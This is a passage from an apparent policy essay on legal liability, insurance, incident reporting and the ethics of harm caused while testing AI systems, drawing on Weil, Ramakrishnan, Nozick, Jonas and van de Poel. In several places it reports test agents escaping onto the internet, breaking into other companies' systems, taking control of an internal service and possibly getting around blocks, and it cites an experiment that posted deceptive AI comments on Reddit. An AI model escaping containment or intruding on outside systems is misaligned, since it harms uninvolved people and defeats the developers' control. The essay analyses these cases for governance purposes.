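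The formula follows from making the developer's expected bill equal to the expected harm. Let *N* be the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, and *CT* the expected harm from accidents small enough for a court to handle. If every injured person receives *k* times their ordinary damages as punitive damages, the developer expects to pay *k* × *CT* in punitive damages. This equals *N* if *k* = *N*/*CT*, so somebody with ordinary damages of *CP* should receive *N* × *CP*/*CT*. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil adds one more term:

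*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*).

*S* is the punitive award. *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the risk of that injury also halve the risk of disaster, *EP* is 1. If they cut the risk of disaster by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of this measure over all the accidents a court could compensate.

Suppose a test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $500 billion loss, so *N* is $50 million. It also has a 10% chance of an accident that causes $20 million in damage, so *CT* is $2 million. With only one kind of accident, *EP* and *EA* are equal, and the award is

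$50 million × 20/2 = $500 million.

The developer has a 10% chance of paying this, so its expected punitive damages are $50 million, the same as *N*. The award would still be $500 million if the accident did only $1 million in damage, because *CP* and *CT* would shrink together. A near miss can therefore cost a developer a lot under Weil's proposal, although it adds little to a running total of actual harm.

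Weil defines *CT* as expected harm but later writes that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. If the court used the $20 million of actual damage, the award would be only $50 million and the developer's expected payment would be $5 million, a tenth of the risk it took. The proposal therefore achieves its aim only if courts use the expected harm.

The last term makes awards larger for the most revealing accidents. Suppose the developer faces two possible accidents, each with a 10% chance of causing $20 million in damage. In one, an agent escapes and attacks another company, and *EP* is 1. In the other, the system gives bad medical advice, and *EP* is 0.2. The awards would be about $417 million for the escape and $83 million for the advice, and the developer's total expected payment would still be $50 million.

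Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that without this term, developers might work on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little to make a catastrophe less likely. But jurors would have to judge how the risk of catastrophe changes with the risk of small accidents, and they may have very little evidence about either.

Estimating *N* is also difficult. Weil suggests having evaluators consider each route to a disaster, estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking it, and multiply that by the chance that a capable system would take it. For example, a 20% chance that the system is capable and a 1 in 2,000 chance that a capable system would act give the 1 in 10,000 above. The estimate should use only what the developer knew or should have known when it made its decision, so the accident itself can't raise the estimate.

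In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that juries needn't be accurate as long as their errors aren't biased in either direction. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he writes that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size. That is true, but most policies can work with a rougher estimate. A regulator can decide that a test needs better isolation without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but under Weil's formula, that difference would change the award from $500 million to $50 million.

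Current law would prevent most awards of this kind. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that few awards of ten times ordinary damages or more would be acceptable, and the $500 million award is 25 times ordinary damages. Legislators could drop the first requirement but not the constitutional limit, so they might have to charge developers for the risk through a fee instead.

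The proposal also works only if small accidents are common enough. In the example, there are 1,000 for every disaster. If the chance of a small accident were 0.1% instead of 10%, there would be only ten, and the award for each would have to be $50 billion. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, accepts that regulators may have to approve AI systems in advance if small accidents turn out to be rare. A near miss that injures nobody would still cost the developer nothing because, as Choi points out, risky conduct alone isn't grounds for a negligence claim. For example, a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket but wouldn't be liable for negligence.

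### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule because it already covers tests, internal use and stolen models, and because courts can adjust it to account for a model's public benefits.

Weil objects that negligence law can't hold a developer liable if it took every known precaution before releasing or running a model nobody knew how to make safe. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead can itself be careless. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, one of the judges wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. American courts have applied similar reasoning to drugs too dangerous for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

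This is a good answer to whether a developer should have run a test at all, but a less convincing one to how many tests it should have run. A jury could decide that nobody should let hacking agents near the open internet, but it would struggle to say that the developer in the earlier example should have stopped after seven batches instead of eight.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a developer can't pay for the worst outcome. He imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets and, without precautions, a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The last two columns of the table show the costs of his three options.

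| Precautions | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Negligence works better than strict liability in this case. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic precautions because it can't lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence, if courts require the advanced precautions, the developer chooses those, because it can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic ones.

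But Ramakrishnan's figures don't support his further view that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive precautions. Even with no precautions, the developer's expected loss is only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. Spending $200 million to avoid that loss makes no financial sense for the developer under any liability rule, although it is the best choice for society as a whole.

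A developer that has already caused a disaster may have even less to lose. Ramakrishnan warns that such a developer might take bigger risks while the lawsuits continue, in the hope of earning enough to survive.

People suing for negligence must also show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused their injury. This should be fairly easy if the developer left a test connected to the internet and an agent escaped through that connection. It is harder if the developer is accused of testing too little, because the victim must show that more tests would have found the fault and prevented the injury. Courts sometimes relax this requirement. One American court held that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happened, a jury could infer that the act caused it.

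Choi thinks a more lenient version of negligence might suit AI while safety practices are still changing. Doctors generally avoid liability if they follow an established practice in their field, even when other doctors disagree with it. Under that rule, a developer could defend a badly monitored test by showing that its competitors ran theirs the same way.

Ramakrishnan's defence is therefore qualified. He concludes that no liability rule can deal adequately with harms larger than a developer's assets or with a developer's reasons to avoid learning about risks, and that governments urgently need to regulate before harm occurs.

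### Supervising the company instead of each model

Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball set out one form of such regulation in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their rules would apply to a company because of its characteristics, such as heavy spending on AI research, rather than because one of its models crossed a computing threshold. California's SB 53 already takes this approach in part by reserving its heaviest duties for large developers.

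Under the lightest version, which Ramakrishnan quotes in his later article, companies would disclose important facts about their riskiest activities, including training, safety tests and internal use. They would also have to report when a model might have developed a particularly dangerous ability. The strictest version would resemble the supervision of nuclear power.

A regulator of this kind wouldn't need to decide whether OpenAI was testing its research model or using it internally, or whether it ever planned to sell it. It could also assess all of a developer's tests together, which reviews of individual models don't do. The main weakness is that a small company could do something very dangerous without meeting the conditions for supervision.

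The proposal would charge developers for breaking rules but wouldn't compensate anyone, so it would need to operate alongside liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues give another reason to combine the two. If liability is the only control, the companies that release the most powerful models may be the ones most overconfident about safety, whereas a regulator can require the same precautions of everyone.

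### Mandatory testing and liability together

The economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles model a similar combination in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They assume that nobody knows in advance how much harm a new algorithm will do to outsiders, and that testing can reveal some of it before general release. They also allow for limited liability, which caps how much a developer can lose. They find that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval is enough by itself. If testing is cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best possible result, even when that liability is limited.

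Suppose a product will earn its developer $100 million but has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The developer has $1 billion, and a $20 million test would reveal whether the product is harmful.

| Rules | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Mandatory testing only | Tests, then releases the product even if it is harmful |
| Liability only | Releases without testing, expecting to make $90 million instead of $79 million |
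| Both | Tests, and cancels the product if it is harmful |

Liability works in the last case even though the developer could pay only a tenth of the damage. Once the developer knows that the product is harmful, releasing it would mean losing $1 billion to earn $100 million. Before the test, the developer faced only a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, which wasn't enough to make it pay for the test.

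Requiring approval could also stop the harmful product, if the regulator saw the test results. But a developer that needs approval and has no liability has too little reason to choose a safer design, because outsiders bear whatever risk the regulator allows.

The result depends on testing being cheap, and a test's cost includes harm to outsiders. Here the test prevents about $99 million in expected losses. If it also had a 1% chance of letting an agent cause $10 billion in damage, that would add $100 million in expected costs, more than the test saves. Requiring a test is therefore good policy if developers can isolate it properly, but may be bad policy if they can't.

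### What insurers cover

Insurance could make liability more effective by paying damages that a developer can't afford. Insurers could also charge less to developers who take better precautions, though van der Merwe and colleagues note that some experts think insurers have less influence over safety than people claim. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil's current plan would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

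The insurance available falls far short of the risks in these proposals. In 2024 Weil put the limit for any policy at around $10 billion, and few AI developers are likely to have anything close to that. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million wouldn't cover the $500 million award in the near-miss example, and California doesn't allow insurers to pay punitive damages.

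Some insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI risks. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, has had standard forms since January 2026 that let them exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. A developer may still be able to buy specialist cover, but it can't assume that its ordinary policy will pay if a test injures somebody.

The nuclear industry deals with a similar shortage by sharing the cost. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American plant operator buys private insurance, and all the operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps liability at about that amount. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a comparable plan for AI, in which developers would jointly cover damage that one of them couldn't pay for. Riskier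 companies would pay larger shares, based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue.

This would help victims and give developers a reason to watch one another. But computing power and revenue are poor measures of care. If the formula used only those two figures, a developer that isolated its agents better would pay no less, so the formula would also have to count precautions.

### Whether developers would test and report less

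Any charge for harm during testing could lead developers to run fewer tests, search their records less thoroughly or report less of what they find. Ramakrishnan points out that makers of toxic substances have long had this incentive, because studying a product can create evidence for lawsuits over it. The incentive may be stronger in AI, because regulators in older industries can require tests and reports.

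Charging developers for harm during development could make AI more dangerous unless they also pay for harm after release, because they may skip worthwhile tests. Suppose a test causes $1 million in expected harm to outsiders but prevents $5 million in harm to later users. A developer that pays only for the test's harm has a reason to skip it. Making the developer also pay for harm to users would give it a reason to run the test. Some tests are too dangerous to be worthwhile, so running fewer tests isn't always bad.

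Changing the liability rule doesn't solve the problem of getting developers to search for risks and report them. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest strict liability for some risks, because a developer would then have less to fear from records showing that it was careless. Ramakrishnan answers that such records could still lead to punitive damages, and that strict liability makes evidence about what caused an accident more damaging. Poor test logs make a developer harder to sue under both strict liability and negligence, but under negligence they can also count against it.

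Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removing their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has collected around two million reports, which suggests people will report near misses if doing so is safe.

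An AI version of NASA's aviation incident reporting system could protect engineers and companies from fines for near misses they report promptly, while leaving injured people free to sue. It would be less useful for comparing developers, because a company with many voluntary reports may just be more honest. NASA's reports are also voluntary, so they can't show how often mistakes happen.

Legislators could also penalise concealment. Suppose reporting an accident would cost a developer $5 million, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will discover it anyway. The developer saves money by hiding the accident unless

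0.2 × ($5 million + penalty) ≥ $5 million,

so the extra penalty has to be at least $20 million. If the chance of discovery were 5%, it would have to be $95 million.

Penalties for concealment haven't stopped it in other industries, perhaps because managers who expect to keep a secret don't take the prospect of a fine seriously. Cruise withheld information about its San Francisco crash although regulators could punish it for doing so. American companies must report dangerous consumer products promptly, yet Gree agreed in 2021 to pay $91 million in a criminal case over its failure to promptly report dehumidifiers that caught fire.

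Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for accidents, disclose them or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors of a company that had hired no investigators could be personally liable. These penalties would address a failure to search as well as deliberate concealment. But they apply only after a victim has sued successfully, and a company that never learns an AI agent was in its systems won't sue. Regular outside audits would help more, because they raise the chance of discovery. Kierans and colleagues propose standard safety documentation that auditors could check, modelled on nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare.

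Charging developers for risky activity itself may be better than charging them only for the accidents that someone finds. At Anthropic's rate of one break-in per 47,000 runs, a fee of about $106 per run would raise as much on average as a charge of $5 million per break-in. A developer couldn't lower the fee by searching less for break-ins, and its computing records would make the number of runs hard to hide. It could earn a discount by showing inspectors that its agents had no route to the internet. Unlike a charge per accident, the fee would also treat lucky and unlucky developers the same.

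Regulators would still need a reliable accident rate to set the fee, and they couldn't get one from voluntary reports or from OpenAI's disputed list of incidents. Outside auditors could search a random sample of each developer's transcripts, but the samples would have to be very large. If break-ins occurred at the same rate as at Anthropic, an auditor who searched 47,000 transcripts would have about a 37% chance of finding none.

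## Can a safe final system make up for earlier harm?

Even a perfect record of a developer's accidents wouldn't settle how to judge one that hurt people and then built a safe system. The argument that the safe system makes up for the harm has four premises:

1. The developer couldn't have learned what it needed to know without causing the harm.
2. What it learned made the final system safer.
3. The final system prevents more harm than the developer caused.
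4. Only the total amount of harm matters.

### Where the offsetting argument can fail

Suppose a company tests delivery drones over a town, and the drones injure two residents. The tests show that the drones handle gusts between buildings badly. The company fixes this, and the finished drones replace delivery vans and prevent 20 road injuries.

The company might have been able to find the same fault over an empty field. If so, the 20 prevented injuries can't justify the two it caused, because it could have prevented the 20 without hurting anyone. The same objection applies to Uber's test in Tempe.

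Or perhaps only flights over the town could reveal the fault, but the company then scrapped its navigation software and bought another firm's, which never had the fault. The finished drones still prevent 20 injuries, but discovering the fault did not help them do so. An AI developer that abandons one model and builds the next in a different way could easily be in this position.

The lesson might also work as intended, but the company might close after its drones have prevented only one injury. The total harm would then be greater than if it had never started. The company couldn't have known how long it would stay in business when it decided to run the tests.

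Finally, suppose the finished drones prevent the 20 injuries, but the two residents had objected to the tests and lived outside the delivery area. Total harm has fallen by 18 injuries, but many people would still think the company had wronged those two residents. If only the total matters, the reduction makes up for their injuries. Someone who holds that premise can accept this implication, so the case doesn't refute the premise.

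### Objections to counting only the total

The philosopher Hans Jonas examined the same problem in medical research in *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1976). He distinguished averting a disaster from promoting a good, a distinction the President's Council on Bioethics discussed in *Toward a "Richer Bioethics"* (2002). Jonas argued that a society facing an epidemic can ask for sacrifices that it couldn't ask for in normal times. But most medical research improves conditions that a society can survive, so he considered progress optional and saw no duty to hurry it.

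Jonas also thought that researchers should volunteer for experiments first, followed by people who understand and share the purpose, and that those who understand least should come last. By that ordering, an AI developer should put its own computers at risk before anyone else's. An agent that escapes onto the internet reverses the order, because the people it reaches don't know about the test.

In *Distributive Justice* (1974), Robert Nozick objects more generally to judging by results. Under a historical principle, whether people are entitled to their property depends on how they got it, while under an end-state principle it depends only on who has what. A thief isn't entitled to what he stole, even though his victims could have given it to him.

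Nozick's distinction between historical and end-state principles also applies to harm. The final-safety standard is an end-state principle. The cumulative-harm standard counts what happened along the way, but Nozick points out that adding up results over time doesn't make a principle historical. Suppose one developer's tests injure 40 well-informed, paid volunteers and another's injure 40 strangers equally badly. Both developers have caused the same total harm. A historical judgment would also depend on whether the injured people had agreed to the risk, whether the developer was careless and whether it had compensated them.

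Elsewhere in the same book, Nozick contrasts harming one person for the good of others with going to the dentist. A dental patient bears the pain and gets the benefit, but Nozick argues that society isn't a larger person who can do both. Thomas Nagel (1981), in *Libertarianism Without Foundations*, replies that people can add up harm without believing in such a person. They only need to think that harm to ten people is worse than similar harm to one. Nagel's reply shows that adding up harm makes sense, but not that a developer may harm one person to spare ten others.

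The people harmed by development are also seldom the ones who benefit. Amanda Askell (2016), in *Can we offset immorality?*, distinguishes preventing a harm from compensating for it. If you take a housemate's yoghurt and replace it before she gets home, she loses nothing. If you miss her game and take her to dinner to make up for it, she loses something but may be happy with the exchange. A safe final system usually neither prevents nor compensates for the harm to people hurt during testing. The essay *carbon offsetting* points out that repairing a car's bad brakes makes the car acceptable to drive because the repair prevents the harm. Repairing them after hitting a pedestrian protects other pedestrians but doesn't help the one who was hit.

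This objection is weaker if the same people face the risk and get the benefit. A summary of a 2022 talk by the philosopher Christian Barry, in Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy*, discusses when people can justify a risky act because it belongs to a set of acts that together impose no risk on the same group. Barry and Garrett Cullity think that people can often justify emitting carbon this way if they remove the same amount from the air, but usually not if they prevent other emissions instead. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks* disputes where they draw the line.

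Suppose a test gives each of a million people a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury, and the resulting fix cuts each person's later risk from 5 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The test will injure about ten people, but it lowers everyone's overall risk, so they all have a reason to accept it in advance. The test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face didn't spread its risk so evenly, because the agents targeted a company as a possible source of the answers.

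### The people harmed by delay

Waiting can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new system would prevent 100 deaths a month, and testing it in public would kill 20 people but bring its release forward by six months. Forbidding the test would save those 20 people and let 600 others die. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, has no reason to give those 600 lives less weight, even though nobody can identify the people in advance and their families will probably never sue. RAND used the same reasoning in its estimates for self-driving cars.

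This is a serious argument for accepting some development harm. Road deaths don't threaten a country's survival, so Jonas would probably have seen safer cars as an improvement rather than the prevention of a disaster. But his distinction doesn't fully answer the argument, because people still die while waiting for safer cars.

Consequentialism doesn't excuse careless testing. Consequentialists compare a test with every available alternative, so they would condemn a developer that could have learned as much from a better-isolated test. Askell, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), says that the worse an act is, the less likely it is that doing it and then making up for it is the best option. She adds that this practice would weaken useful social norms, and that people who get used to it will probably behave worse overall. A company that expects a later product to make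 up for an accident could also come to behave worse.

The argument also doesn't justify leaving victims without compensation. If a test causes 10 units of harm and prevents 100, somebody can pay the victims in full and society will still be better off. The United States taxes each vaccine dose to compensate people injured by vaccines, although vaccines prevent far more harm than they cause.

### Blame, compensation and permission

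The question of whether a safe system makes up for earlier harm combines three others, which can have different answers. Whether the developer acted wrongly depends on what it knew and what else it could have done. Whether it owes compensation depends mainly on whom it harmed. Whether regulators should let it continue depends on what it is likely to do next.

| Case | Did the developer act wrongly? | Does it owe compensation? | Should regulators let it continue? |
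|---|---|---|---|
| A carefully isolated test damages a stranger's server through a flaw nobody could have found | No | Arguably yes | Yes, after fixing the flaw |
| A test left open to the internet happens to hurt nobody | Yes | No | Not until it closes the connection |
| A careless test injured someone years ago, but the developer has since replaced its managers and methods | Yes | Yes, if it hasn't already paid | Yes |
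| A developer with a clean record proposes to test a model that no known method can contain | Not yet | No | No |

The stranger with the damaged server would probably lose a negligence case but win under strict liability. The moral argument for compensation is that the developer chose to run the test and expected to benefit from it, while the stranger did neither.

A safe final system matters mainly for deciding whether the developer should be allowed to continue, because it is evidence about what the developer will do next. It can also support the developer's claim that running a test was right, if the developer had good reason to expect the test to improve safety, but it doesn't compensate anyone for their losses.

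Permission can also depend on compensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick thinks people with a right against some harm may forbid others to inflict it without compensation. A testing permit that required insurance would apply the same idea.

A developer can still have to answer for the harm a test causes, even if the test was justified. Jonas wrote that in human experimentation we may find that "we must sin and fall into guilt". The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly thought that in politics the public may be right to approve of a decision, but the people it injured can still refuse to accept the justification.

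### Two careless developers and one accident

Suppose two developers each leave the same kind of test connected to the internet. One developer's agent breaks into a hospital's records, while the other's never finds the connection. Williams and Nagel called this problem moral luck, where we judge people partly by things they couldn't control.

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel imagines a driver who hasn't had his brakes checked recently and kills a child who runs into the road. An equally negligent driver who meets no child will hardly blame himself. Nagel suggests that people seem to decide how much blame someone deserves by multiplying the fault by the seriousness of the result. Taken literally, that formula would clear any careless developer that hurt nobody. That can't be right, and Nagel accepts that the lucky driver deserves slight blame. He finds it paradoxical that blaming people for bad luck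 seems irrational but is very hard to give up.

In *How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility*, Rudy Hiller (2016) argues that the paradox arises only if responsibility requires total control, and that a fair opportunity to avoid the harm is enough. On that view, the first developer is responsible for the break-in at the hospital because it could have closed the connection. But this doesn't explain why the second developer should get less blame for making the same mistake.

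Susan Wolf's *The Moral of Moral Luck* offers a more useful answer, which is that the two drivers are equally at fault but the one who killed a child should accept more responsibility for what followed. Similarly, the two developers deserve equal blame and should face the same limits on their next tests, but only one of them has to compensate a hospital. Nagel thinks strict liability may be useful in law but seems irrational as a moral position. This problem largely disappears if a court can make a developer pay without condemning it.

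Williams's main example was a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons people who depend on him in order to paint. Williams thought only success could justify this choice, and the painter can't know beforehand whether he will succeed. A developer that expects a safe final system to excuse its tests makes a similar bet. But even success wouldn't oblige the people the painter abandoned to accept his justification. Nagel adds that some acts are so bad or so risky "that no results can make them all right".

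Knowing the result also makes it harder to judge what a developer should have foreseen. After an accident, people notice the warnings that preceded it and forget similar ones that came to nothing. OpenAI's alert of 27 June looks decisive now, but a fair judge would want to know how many similar alerts staff had seen and how those turned out. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then staff knew agents had taken control of an internal service. Hindsight can also make a reckless test look safe if the developer was lucky.

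An accident can still be evidence of carelessness. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 1% chance of an accident each year, while the rest are careless and have a 5% chance. If a developer has an accident and investigators know nothing else about it, the probability that it was careless is 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%. But if they already know that two developers made the same mistake, an accident at one of them is not evidence that it was more careless than the other.

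Developers could record their estimate of a test's risk before running it. Reviewers could then assess the plan from that record without knowing how the test turned out.

### When outsiders can't consent

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Ibo van de Poel, 2015) sets out 16 conditions, adapted from the ethics of research on human subjects, that people can apply before anyone knows the result. It treats the introduction of any technology with little operating experience as a social experiment, since nobody can predict all its effects.

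| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor data and risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop the experiment; contain risks as far as reasonably possible; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid becoming locked in to the technology; don't undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
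| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let the people affected influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse any harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

Van de Poel requires democratic approval instead of consent from every person affected. A developer often can't identify all of those people, and the information they would need may not exist. Requiring everyone's consent would also let any one person veto something that would greatly benefit everybody else. He relies on the other conditions for autonomy and justice to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people.

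He also doesn't require proof that the benefits will outweigh the risks, because nobody can calculate either accurately for a new technology. This is a problem for the offsetting argument, which depends on that calculation. A developer can make the calculation afterwards, but by then the developer has already exposed people to the risk.

Van de Poel's conditions would be demanding for a test of hacking ability. The developer would have to use simulations, monitor its agents, scale up gradually, get a public body's approval and announce the tests. Outsiders would need a way to report an intrusion and get the test stopped, and the developer would have to set aside money to compensate them.

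Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet. A company could ask the developer to keep agents out of its systems, but the agents might get around the block, and few companies can leave the internet. Strong isolation of the agents therefore has to provide much of the protection that consent would otherwise give. Democratic approval is also incomplete, because officials in California can't consent on behalf of people abroad whose systems an agent might enter.

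Sometimes the people affected belong to a community that developers or researchers can consult. In one experiment, researchers secretly posted AI-generated comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some of the comments claimed false professional or trauma-related identities. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of the comments released after the experiment ended, argues that such research can harm a community as well as its members, and suggests consulting the community beforehand.

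When individual consent is impossible, *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) suggests getting a group's consent, giving public notice or asking an independent ethics board to waive consent. A waiver gives the people affected the least say. Group consent would have suited the Reddit experiment, but it's much less useful for a hacking test because the developer doesn't know whom an escaped agent might attack.

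The conditions can also vary with how much an AI system does by itself. Van de Poel helped adapt them for schools in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommends gradual testing for tools that assist a teacher, and would require it when the teacher hands over some oversight to the tool. By the same reasoning, an agent that works alone for days needs stricter limits than one that asks a person to approve each step.

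Van de Poel intends each of his conditions as a moral duty that a stronger moral reason can override, not as an item on a checklist. In a fast-moving epidemic, a developer might be justified in testing a system before a public body had time to approve it. Wanting to release a product before a competitor does wouldn't be a strong enough reason.
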